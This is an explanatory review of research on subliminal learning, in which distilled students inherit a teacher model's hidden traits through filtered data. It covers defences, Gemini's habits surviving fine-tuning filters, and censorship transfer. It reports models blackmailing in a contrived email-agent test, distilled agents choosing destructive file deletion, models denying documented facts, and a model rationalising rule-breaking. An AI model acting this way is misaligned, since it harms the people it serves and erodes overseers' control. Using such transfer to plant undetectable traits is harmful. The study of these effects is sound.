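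The student's steps pointed slightly towards better digit recognition in 78% of cases. The average cosine similarity was only 0.0075, but the effect accumulated over the steps. When the researchers removed this component from every step, accuracy fell to 10% and the student matched the spare outputs just as well as before. Removing the component works as a defence only if one already knows the trait and can measure it. A method that held the student close to its starting outputs early in training left accuracy at 49%.

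The teacher may also have moved too far for the first-order approximation to hold. Zhang and Chen found that in similar networks, the student at first did better as the teacher moved further from the starting point, and then worse. They also trained students on the teacher's outputs for digits alone, when the hidden trait was a habit of confusing trousers with sandals. Even with a shared starting point, two small convolutional networks, a standard type for images, passed on practically none of the habit, and a narrow network of a simpler type passed on about 40%.

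Strictly speaking, the theorem doesn't cover the owl experiment either, because the teacher there has the same parameters as the student and differs only in its prompt. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer a way to close this gap. As a model reads text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. The researchers found that a prompt such as "You love cats" shifts these activations by roughly the same amount each time. Adding that shift, called a steering vector, to a model without the prompt largely reproduces the preference. Adding a fixed vector is much like changing a parameter, so the prompted teacher is close to the one in the theorem.

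They found that the student learns a shift in nearly the same direction. When they removed the vector from the teacher's activations but kept the prompt, the teacher's numbers passed on almost none of the trait. They could also predict which traits would transfer. Adding the vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs didn't make Qwen2.5-7B prefer these animals, and students didn't pick up these preferences from numbers.

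### Replications on open models

Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the number experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-4B and Ministral-8B and confirmed the effect, which was strongest in Qwen. In the most extreme result, a Qwen student trained on numbers from a teacher biased in Donald Trump's favor named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control student. But preferences for elephants, dogs and tigers fell slightly in Qwen, and Ministral showed almost no effect for any trait. The reason is unknown, though Ministral-8B did take on some of the Qwen3 teachers' attitudes in Tang and Yen's experiments.

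Chess moves also passed on preferences, though less strongly than numbers did. The effect grew when the researchers limited the teacher to single digits, although they had expected shorter numbers to leave less room for a hidden signal. A simple classifier trained to distinguish the numbers of a teacher that preferred pandas from those of a control did only slightly better than chance, scoring 0.53 where guessing scores 0.5.

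The effect depends heavily on how the student is trained. Most of these experiments use LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the model and trains a small addition to it. The rank sets the size of the addition. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that a Qwen student's preference for wolves rose from 1% at rank 2 to 50% at rank 32, then fell to 10% at rank 512. With full fine-tuning, the effect disappeared. The system prompt also mattered. Without the system prompt used in training, the student that had named the wolf 50% of the time did so only 13% of the time, not much above the original model's 9%.

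Calling the effect an artifact of LoRA now looks too strong. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that students that can also produce images kept most of the effect up to rank 256. They became about 48 times as likely to give the teacher's preferred answer at rank 8, and 31 times as likely at rank 256. Fully fine-tuned students of a cat-loving teacher also still generated cats more often than the original model did. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) also observed transfer under full fine-tuning, in a very small model. The strength of the effect evidently depends on the settings, but avoiding LoRA is not reliable protection.

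### When teacher and student start differently

Tang and colleagues also provide the best evidence on how closely related the teacher and student must be. They used Pythia, a family of small research models with several versions, some sharing their initial random parameters and others sharing the order of their pretraining data. The table shows how many students had a stronger preference for the target animal than every control student, and the median gain among those students.

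| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial parameters, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial parameters, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo, another family | 14% | 2.5 |

Subliminal learning therefore does not require the teacher and student to share a starting point, but the effect is usually small without one. The strongest results between different Pythia models often came after training long enough to harm the student's general language ability.

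These figures fit Blank and colleagues' explanation that a vector representing an owl preference also affects unrelated output, such as numbers, in ways that differ between models. Steering vectors from Qwen and OLMo were most useful for predicting the biased output of the model they came from. The share of the signal carried by number frequencies alone may also vary between models. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers drawn at the teacher's frequencies, 40% to 92% of the effect remained in Pythia but only 5% to 36% in OLMo.

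Related models have less of an advantage when the student writes its own text and the teacher only supplies probabilities, as in one of Tang and Yen's experiments. In Tang and colleagues' version of this setup, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and pairs with the same base model had no consistent advantage. The teacher assigns a probability to every possible next token, including "bear", even where the student never writes the word. Removing animal names from the loss greatly reduced the transfer.

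### More data makes the trait clearer

Dong and colleagues found that students picked up the teacher's preference more reliably from larger datasets. The signal is consistent, so, like a systematic error, it remains as more data averages out the noise. They tested 16 animal preferences and counted how often the student's preference for the teacher's favorite animal grew more than its preference for any other. This happened for 2 animals with 1,000 examples and for 14 with 40,000. With small datasets, the student often came to prefer a similar animal instead, such as lions when the teacher loved tigers.

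Repetition doesn't explain this, because when every student trained on 60,000 examples in total, those with more distinct examples picked up the trait more clearly. Training on numbers from the "evil" teacher led to unsafe answers in 10.7% of cases with 10,000 examples, 23.0% with 20,000 and 33.7% with 40,000, so a test on a small sample of the data would have underestimated the damage. The student's tendency to begin with a refusal when given openly harmful requests hardly changed. Tang and Yen likewise saw no consistent effect on responses to such requests, so a standard refusal test could miss the change in both cases.

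### Ten generations

If students become teachers, a trait might die out or survive indefinitely. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-7B to prefer owls. Only these first teachers saw text about owls. Each wrote number lists to train a fresh copy of the base model, which then wrote lists for the next, and so on for ten generations.

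The teachers mentioned owls in every answer to questions that required choosing an animal. The first generation of students did so in 55.6% of answers and the tenth in 21.1%, while the original model never did in 300 attempts. Most of the drop occurred between the teachers and the first generation, and the decline then slowed. Ten generations are too few to tell whether the rate would eventually reach zero.

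The three chains are not typical, because the researchers chose two of the teachers by how much of their output passed the filter. Eight teachers that differed only in their random seed all mentioned owls every time, but the filter kept between 1.5% and 96.5% of each teacher's replies. A teacher that keeps writing about owls produces few clean number lists, so a very strong trait may pass on less than a moderate one.

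The students' behaviour again depended on the system prompt. The tenth generation never mentioned owls without the one used in training, but its activations were still shifted in the teachers' direction. Adding the students' own shift to the original model made it mention owls in 19% of answers without any system prompt. A trainer who tested these students only without the system prompt would have concluded that the trait was gone.

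### Agents that delete files

Unlike a fondness for owls, a bad habit can do damage in an agent, a model that acts through software tools. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained a Llama-3.1-8B teacher on 150 tasks in which deleting something was the right response. The teacher then wrote plans for safe tasks such as producing reports. They filtered out every plan that named a destructive tool or contained a word such as "remove" or "clean", and trained a student on the rest.

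The tests gave the model ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file that it could either delete or handle in a reversible way. In one test the model wrote a single plan, and in another it worked in a simulated system, where it could look things up before acting.

| Model | Destructive first choice in a single plan | Simulated episodes that ended in destruction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B before training | 1.2% | 6.4% |
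| Student of a teacher trained on random harmless tasks | 16.4% | 5.4% |
| Student of a teacher trained on the same 150 tasks with reversible actions | 6.9% | 11.2% |
| Student of the deleting teacher | 35.5% | 33.9% |

The second row shows why single-plan tests can mislead. Imitating short plans apparently teaches a student to commit to an action at once, and some of those actions are destructive regardless of what the teacher preferred. The difference between the last two rows is better evidence that the student inherited a trait from its teacher.

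The 35.5% figure is the average of three training runs that gave 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8%. With so much variation, the experiment shows that the effect exists but gives little information about its size. The researchers also had another model check the filtered data for any hint of deletion, and it removed one of 1,200 plans. Retraining without that plan raised the rate in the weakest run from 8.8% to 27.8%. Removing a single harmful plan is very unlikely to have caused that increase, so the change must be mostly chance.

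The filter itself may have passed on information. It kept only 64, 245 and 127 of 400 plans in the three runs, and the student showed the habit most often in the run where the fewest plans survived. Even if every surviving plan was harmless, the mix of tasks that remained could still reflect the teacher's habit. This can't be the whole explanation, because with larger models the filter kept most of the plans and the habit still transferred. Dang and colleagues could not identify what transmitted the habit.

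### Finding a trait nobody has named

Most defences require knowing what to look for. *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) proposes STIFLE, a method that works from the student's parameters instead. The teacher writes datasets for several different tasks, and a separate copy of the base model trains on each. The copies' parameters change differently because tasks such as summarising news and continuing code require different skills, but the teacher's hidden trait should push all of them in the same direction by about the same amount.

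Here is an invented example with one direction for the trait and one for a skill:

| Training data | Change along the trait | Change along the skill |
|---|---|---|
| Number lists | 1.1 | 2 |
| Code | 1.1 | 10 |
| News summaries | 0.8 | 6 |
| Mean | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| Variance | 0.02 | 10.7 |
| Mean divided by variance | 50 | 0.56 |

The average change points mostly along the skill. Dividing by the variance makes the result point mostly along the trait instead, because the changes vary more across datasets along the skill than along the trait. In general, if $\bar\Delta$ is the average parameter change and $S$ is the covariance matrix of the changes across datasets, the estimated trait direction is $S^{-1}\bar\Delta$, scaled to length 1. Egan and colleagues prove that this estimate comes close to the true direction under three main conditions: the trait must be much more consistent across datasets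 than any skill, its strength must not vary with the skills, and the changes specific to one task must cancel out on average.

They tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B with animal preferences and ten kinds of data, estimating the direction from nine and applying it to the tenth. Subtracting the right amount of this direction removed the preference and left the student's performance on its task intact. Subtracting about five to eight times the full amount made the student bring up the animal in answers to unrelated questions. This would reveal the trait to someone who didn't know about it, but by that point the student's performance on its task had collapsed.

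The method always returns some direction, even if there is no hidden trait, so a person still has to interpret the result. It could pick out a harmless habit that the teacher shows everywhere, such as frequent use of bullet points. The tests favoured the method because the teacher had the same system prompt for every dataset. A trait that appears only in certain situations would probably be harder to find.

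### Evolved instructions

Evolved instructions give a teacher more ways to pass on traits than number lists do, because they are full of meaningful text. The Phantom Transfer experiments found that such text can carry preferences even between unrelated model families. The danger of subliminal learning is greatest when the student and teacher are closely related. WizardLM's teacher was ChatGPT and its student was built on LLaMA, so the two were not close relatives. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, however, a Gemma-2-2B student learned from a fine-tuned version of itself. A company creates the same close relationship if it fine-tunes a base model, has the result rewrite and answer a few hundred thousand instructions, and trains its next model from the same base.

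Checking the text cannot show whether a trait has passed on. The filters in these experiments were far stricter than any that would leave a dataset useful, and a model that read every remaining plan flagged almost nothing. A better check is to train a control student on answers from a version of the teacher without the suspected trait, then compare the two students' behaviour. The comparison should use the full amount of data, several training runs and more than one system prompt. If the trait is unknown, the trainer could split the evolved data by subject and try STIFLE, though nobody has tested it on this kind of data.

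Choosing an unrelated teacher reduces the risk, but the student may learn less well. Qian and colleagues' student learned mathematics best from solutions in its own style, corrected by a larger model of the same family. The teacher that is easiest to learn from may therefore be the most likely to pass on a hidden trait.

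## Gemini's inherited habits: teacher traits that survive filtering

In the experiments with owls and numbers, researchers gave the teacher its trait on purpose. Google's Gemini models have some odd habits that nobody seems to have introduced deliberately. They sometimes deny what year it is, express distress when users keep correcting them, and use blackmail in a contrived test. In Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?* (2026), Engels and Nanda looked for the source of these habits in supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and tried to explain why deleting the examples that show them has so little effect.

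In an earlier study, Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, the same team took two Gemini models that had only been pretrained and gave them Gemini's supervised fine-tuning, without the reinforcement learning that normally follows. These models behaved much like the finished products on a range of safety tests, which suggests that the behaviour comes largely from supervised fine-tuning. The researchers don't extend this to other model families, and the result may partly mean that Gemini's later training does little to change such behaviour.

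### The three habits

A judge model scores each habit in its own test:

- **Date confusion.** Gemini summarises 800 documents dated 2026. The score is the share of cases in which it doubts, in its reasoning or its answer, that it really is 2026.
- **Distress.** A user repeatedly tells Gemini that it is wrong. The judge rates the intensity of the negative emotion in its replies from 0 to 10.
- **Blackmail.** Gemini acts as an email agent at a company, finds out about an affair, and could use it as leverage. The score is the share of cases in which it does.

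The researchers call the blackmail scenario highly contrived, so a high score is weak evidence of what a model would do in ordinary use. The scenario is still a convenient test of inheritance because hardly any fine-tuning data contains blackmail.

### Swapping the prompts and the teacher

Olmo 3, an open model, doesn't show these habits after its own fine-tuning. Its pretrained base model, its fine-tuning prompts and the answers to them all differ from Gemini's, and any of the three could be responsible, so the researchers changed them separately. They drew 10,000 random prompts from Olmo's fine-tuning data and trained the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on them several times, each time with answers from a different source. Olmo's original answers came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1.

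| Student | Prompts | Answers | Date confusion and blackmail | Distress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini's | Gemini's | Present | Highest |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Olmo's | Gemini 3.1 Pro's | Present | Lower |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Olmo's | Olmo's original ones | Largely absent | Lower |
| Olmo 3 | Olmo's | Olmo's original ones | Largely absent | Much lower still |

The second and third rows have the same student and the same prompts, so the answers must account for most of the difference in date confusion and blackmail. Answers from two other open models, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1, fit the pattern. Students tended to show more of a habit if their teacher showed more of it, but they doubted the date less often than their teachers did and blackmailed more often.

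Olmo's blackmail score is low because it hardly ever identifies the opportunity. That explanation doesn't apply to the Gemini student trained on Olmo's answers, which identified the opportunity only slightly less often than the other students and was the least likely to blackmail when it did.

### Replacing answers and deleting prompts

The researchers next mixed the two sets of answers at random. Date confusion rose steadily with the share of answers from Gemini. The blackmail results were noisier, and a smaller share of Gemini's answers was enough to produce blackmail.

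They then looked for particular prompts that might matter. A judge picked out 734 of the 10,000 prompts on which either Gemini's or Olmo's answer mentioned a date, and 540 on which either answer involved role-play. The researchers used the first set to study date confusion and the second to study blackmail, and the results had the same form:

| Selected prompts | All other prompts | Habit in the student |
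|---|---|---|
| Gemini's answers | Olmo's answers | Present |
| Deleted | Olmo's answers | Largely absent |
| Olmo's answers | Gemini's answers | Largely absent |
| Deleted | Gemini's answers | Present |

Changing which model answered 5% to 7% of the prompts was enough to add or remove the habit. But deleting those prompts had almost no effect, so a filter that removed exactly those examples would have failed to remove the habit.

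A hypothetical calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the strength of the student's doubt about a date is a weighted average over its training examples, and each of the 734 date prompts counts 50 times as much as any other prompt. Suppose also that the strength of doubt is 100% in Gemini's answers about dates, 90% in its other answers, and 0% in Olmo's answers.

| Training data | Resulting doubt |
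|---|---|
| All answers from Gemini | 98% |
| Date prompts deleted, the rest from Gemini | 90% |
| Date prompts from Olmo, the rest from Gemini | 18% |
| Date prompts from Gemini, the rest from Olmo | 80% |

If the trainer deletes the date prompts, the student's answers about the date depend on the rest of its Gemini training data and stay much the same. Having Olmo answer those prompts instead gives the student direct evidence for a different answer. The calculation also reproduces the steady rise under random mixing. It can't explain the 90%, because it is far from obvious why Gemini's answers to unrelated questions should contain any information about the date.

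Three other sets of prompts affected date confusion no more than their size would predict: prompts answered with refusals, prompts from the safety dataset WildGuardMix answered with refusals, and prompts whose answers mentioned possibly being in a simulation. Nearly all of these sets affected blackmail. Using Gemini's answers for 89 WildGuardMix prompts, less than 1% of the data, made a student otherwise taught by Olmo blackmail more.

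The researchers chose these sets by guesswork, and apparently trained only once on each combination, so some of the smaller effects on blackmail may be chance. They suspect that Gemini's blackmail comes from a tendency to role-play, and that a student that inherits the tendency also inherits the blackmail. If they are right, anyone checking the data would need to look for role-play, and searching for threats would not reveal this.

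### Seven explanations

The researchers started with seven possible reasons a habit survives filtering. The swaps make most of them unlikely, at least for date confusion and blackmail.

| Possible reason | After the swaps |
|---|---|
| Mild examples of the habit slip past the filter, and the student generalises from them | Still possible |
| Subliminal learning | Unlikely, because teacher and student had different starting parameters |
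| The student learns that it is Gemini, and adopts what pretraining taught it about Gemini | Unlikely in a simple form, because the three habits behave differently |
| The student infers from all the answers together what kind of assistant it is, and that kind has the habit | Still possible |
| The prompts leave the behaviour open, so the student falls back on its pretraining | Unlikely, because new answers to the same prompts changed the habit |
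| Certain prompts cause the habit whoever answers them | Unlikely for the same reason |
| Pretraining fixes the habit, whatever the fine-tuning | Unlikely for the same reason |

The two remaining explanations are hard to separate. The researchers count the steady effect of random mixing as mild evidence that the student infers a whole character. But the effect fits just as well with the student learning from mild examples that the filter missed, since adding more of Gemini's answers also adds more of those examples. A clean test would need a filter that is certain to catch every mild example, which nobody has.

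The case against subliminal learning is good but incomplete. Tang, Anand and Paulo observed small effects between models with different starting points, so subliminal learning could contribute a little here, but it is unlikely to make a student blackmail more often than its teacher.

### Why distress behaved differently

Distress fell when Gemini 3 Flash trained on Olmo's prompts, and it made little difference which teacher answered them. The distress must therefore come partly from Gemini's own fine-tuning data. That data may contain prompts that frustrate the model and answers that express that frustration. It may also not cover the situation in the test, where a user rejects one answer after another, so the student falls back on pretraining. The researchers did not try to separate these two explanations. Anthropic considered a similar gap in safety training as a possible reason its Claude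 4 model blackmailed in the same kind of test.

Pretraining evidently matters too. When the Gemini and Olmo base models were trained on the same Olmo data, Gemini showed considerably more distress. Deleting examples of negative emotion from Gemini's own data had not removed the habit either, so distress survives filtering like the other two traits, even though it has a different origin.

### The same effect in open models

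Conmy found similar effects in models that anyone can download, which matters because few people can fine-tune Gemini from its pretrained version. According to the summary of this work in *GhostBusters* (Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026), distress, blackmail and political censorship all passed from teacher to student, even after a filter removed the answers that obviously showed them. The experiments used about 20,000 of Olmo's prompts, and the teacher and student always came from different model families.

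For blackmail, the teacher was Google's Gemma 4 31B, which blackmailed in nearly every trial. The student was Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super.

| Student's training data | Blackmail |
|---|---|
| None from this teacher | 4.7% |
| Gemma's answers to all prompts | 25.8% |
| The same, with 844 role-play prompts deleted | 26.2% |
| The same, with those 844 prompts answered by Qwen3.5-9B | 8.7% |

Deleting the role-play prompts didn't lower the blackmail rate, but replacing the answers removed most of the increase, bringing the rate down to 8.7%. That drop is unlikely to be chance, since the rate with the full data ranged from 21% to 31% over three training runs. The result closely matches the one for Gemini, although the two experiments used different models and different sets of role-play prompts. Students don't always inherit the behavior, though, as the pretrained Qwen3.5-9B learned from the same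 teacher and blackmailed in at most 1% of trials.

For distress, Conmy used Gemma 3 27B as the teacher and the pretrained Qwen3.5-9B as the student. A judge removed every answer with even the faintest negative emotion, about 1,000 answers, and the student still averaged 0.68 on the ten-point scale. Combining verdicts from several passes by the judge removed nearly twice as many answers but lowered the average only to 0.63. Both averages were well above that of a student taught by Llama, but they are low on the scale and come mostly from mild remarks.

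Conmy also deleted every answer that mentioned Google, Gemma or similar names. The student then stopped identifying itself as Gemma but expressed just as much distress. This is further evidence against the idea that a student adopts habits from text describing them.

Here the teacher affected distress on Olmo's prompts, whereas in the Gemini study it hardly did. The pretrained Gemini model may already show enough distress to hide an effect this small. Gemma 3 27B is also one of the most easily distressed models, so it had more distress to pass on.

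Conmy could not study date confusion because none of the candidate teachers showed it in a test with 64 documents. Gemini 3 Flash didn't show it either, so the test was probably not sensitive enough. A reader who commented on Google DeepMind's post found date confusion in two Gemma models, but not much more than in a Qwen model, so it may be less specific to Google's models than the study suggests.

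### Censorship that spread

Qwen3.5-9B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, often refuses to discuss topics such as the Tiananmen massacre or repeats the official line on them. On a set of questions about such topics, a judge rated it as actively lying about 44% of the time. Conmy had it answer the 20,000 Olmo prompts, removed everything related to sensitive Chinese topics, and trained a pretrained 3-billion-parameter Llama model on the rest. The student denied about 35% of the documented facts in the test, up from about 1% before training.

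Only 4 of the 20,000 examples touched on such topics, so the filter had almost nothing to remove. The habit must have come from Qwen's answers on other topics, possibly including politics in general.

Conmy then added 660 prompts about China. The student denied 48% of the facts when Qwen supplied the answers to these prompts, and about 5% when the more honest Gemma 3 27B did. As with blackmail, a few hundred answers from another teacher on the relevant subject had more effect than thousands of ordinary answers from the original teacher.

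### Censorship that did not spread

The company CTGT got the opposite result. In *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B on financial reasoning written by DeepSeek V4 Flash, a heavily censored Chinese model. They tested for censorship with pairs of questions, one about a topic that is sensitive in China and the other about a similar event elsewhere. For example, the teacher attributed the famine of the Great Leap Forward to bad weather and mismanaged farming, and would not give a death toll. When asked about the Soviet famine in Ukraine, it named Stalin and forced collectivisation, and put the death toll at three to five million.

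Judges from four American companies scored each answer from 0 to 100 for censorship. The gap is the score for the sensitive question minus the score for its twin. These are the averages for 76 pairs on political topics (the gaps differ slightly from the difference between the columns, because a few pairs had no valid score):

| Model | Sensitive question | Twin | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 71.21 | 25.76 | +45.45 |
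| GPT-OSS-120B before training | 15.75 | 15.32 | +0.43 |
| Trained on its own corrected reasoning | 15.45 | 15.24 | +0.26 |
| Trained on DeepSeek's reasoning | 14.08 | 15.49 | −1.39 |

The censored teacher's student was no more censored after training than before. Of the 152 pairs, 76 concerned economic events, such as a freeze on deposits at village banks in Henan. Across all pairs, the teacher's gap was 32.02 and the student's was 2.58, slightly below the untrained model's 3.94.

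CTGT sells models, and its article advertises the financial skill and low price of the ones it trained, so it has an obvious interest in showing that they are free of censorship. But it published the questions, scoring rules, code and models, so others can check the result. The article also reports that GPT-OSS learned financial reasoning as well from its own corrected attempts as from a strong teacher, which weakens the case for paying for one.

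### Prompts, models or measurement?

Differences in measurement could explain part of the disagreement. Conmy's test doesn't use pairs, so it can't distinguish a student that conceals facts about China from one that gets facts wrong in general, as a model with 3 billion parameters often will. But ignorance alone wouldn't explain why the rate moved from 48% to 5% when only the answers to 660 prompts changed. Pairing can't explain CTGT's result either. A student that had become evasive about everything would have a small gap, but both of its scores would have gone up, and they did not.

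The prompts are a more plausible cause. Olmo's broad mix gives a teacher many more chances to show how it deals with people and opinions than bond yield calculations do. But narrow subjects don't reliably stop students from inheriting a teacher's traits. In Tang and Yen's *Imprinting*, students picked up attitudes to harm from a teacher's correct answers to science and mathematics questions.

The student's earlier training may matter as much. Conmy's Llama had only been pretrained, so it first learned how an assistant behaves from Qwen's answers. GPT-OSS already had settled habits, including how to answer political questions, and the finance training didn't push it to change them. Yet Nemotron had also been fine-tuned before, and it still picked up blackmail.

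The two experiments also used different teachers and students of very different size, so we can't tell which factor decided the outcome. Training GPT-OSS on Olmo's prompts with DeepSeek's answers, and the pretrained Llama on CTGT's financial questions, would do much to settle this. Until then, CTGT's result is good evidence that one way of training was safe with respect to one trait, but it is too narrow to show that censorship doesn't transfer.

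### Reasoning towards a wanted conclusion

Students can also inherit a teacher's way of arguing. In *Motivated reasoning can transfer through supervised distillation* (2026), Koghuashvili used a version of Qwen3.5-9B that had learned to favour gambles and sometimes made up reasons for choosing them. For example, if a rule required a company to take a guaranteed payment instead of betting on a larger one, this model might argue that the rule was never meant for such a good opportunity.

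Koghuashvili had the altered model and the original each answer three sets of prompts. The first set allowed both options, the second included a rule requiring the guaranteed option, and the third was 90% everyday tasks and 10% dilemmas with the same rule. Students that learned from the altered model through supervised fine-tuning alone also began to rationalise. These students were Qwen3.5-9B itself, Gemma 4 12B and a Llama-based model.

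A student could inherit the trait even when the training data contained no dilemma in which an answer could break the rule, so a filter that looks for broken rules would have removed nothing. The data are still more closely related to the trait than number lists are to owls, because they show the teacher preferring gambles and arguing for them. The result matters particularly for students of reasoning models. A trainer who avoids reinforcement learning because it can teach such rationalising may still pass the habit to a student by using a teacher that was trained that way.

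### Testing replacement where the right answers exist

In the Gemini study, the replacement answers came from different models, so they differed in style, length and quality as well as in the habit. A dataset in *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) allows a cleaner comparison. A teacher with a hidden preference, such as one for Ronald Reagan, answers ordinary requests, and each answer is paired with one written without the preference. Draganov and colleagues found that students picked up the preference even after filtering, and even after a different model had paraphrased every answer.

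Rosser and colleagues compared ways of removing the preference from Gemma 3 12B. Replacing suspect answers with their clean counterparts generally worked better than deleting them. Replacing randomly chosen answers also helped somewhat, so part of the benefit comes from having more clean data.

They also used a method to search for the preference without specifying it in advance. For the four preferences in the data, it returned US politics, devotional language, Soviet history and British spelling. This suggests that the filtered answers still contained recognisable traces of the preferences, and supports the view that filters miss mild examples, as when a filter deletes every mention of the United Kingdom but leaves "colour".

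*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) also reports that the preference for Reagan weakened as clean answers replaced more of the others, and that when the others made up a small enough share, the student was no different from an untrained one. However, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026, *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*) found in small models that adding clean data can strengthen a trait, so a trainer still has to test the student afterwards.

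Outside such experiments, trainers don't have a version of the teacher without the trait, so they have to guess which prompts matter and find another model to answer them. For evolved instructions, the second step is easy because another model can answer a few hundred of them at little cost.

Students can also inherit the replacement teacher's habits, though. Qwen3.5-9B was a good choice for removing blackmail from Nemotron because it blackmailed in only 2% of trials, but its ordinary answers also taught Llama to deny what happened in China.
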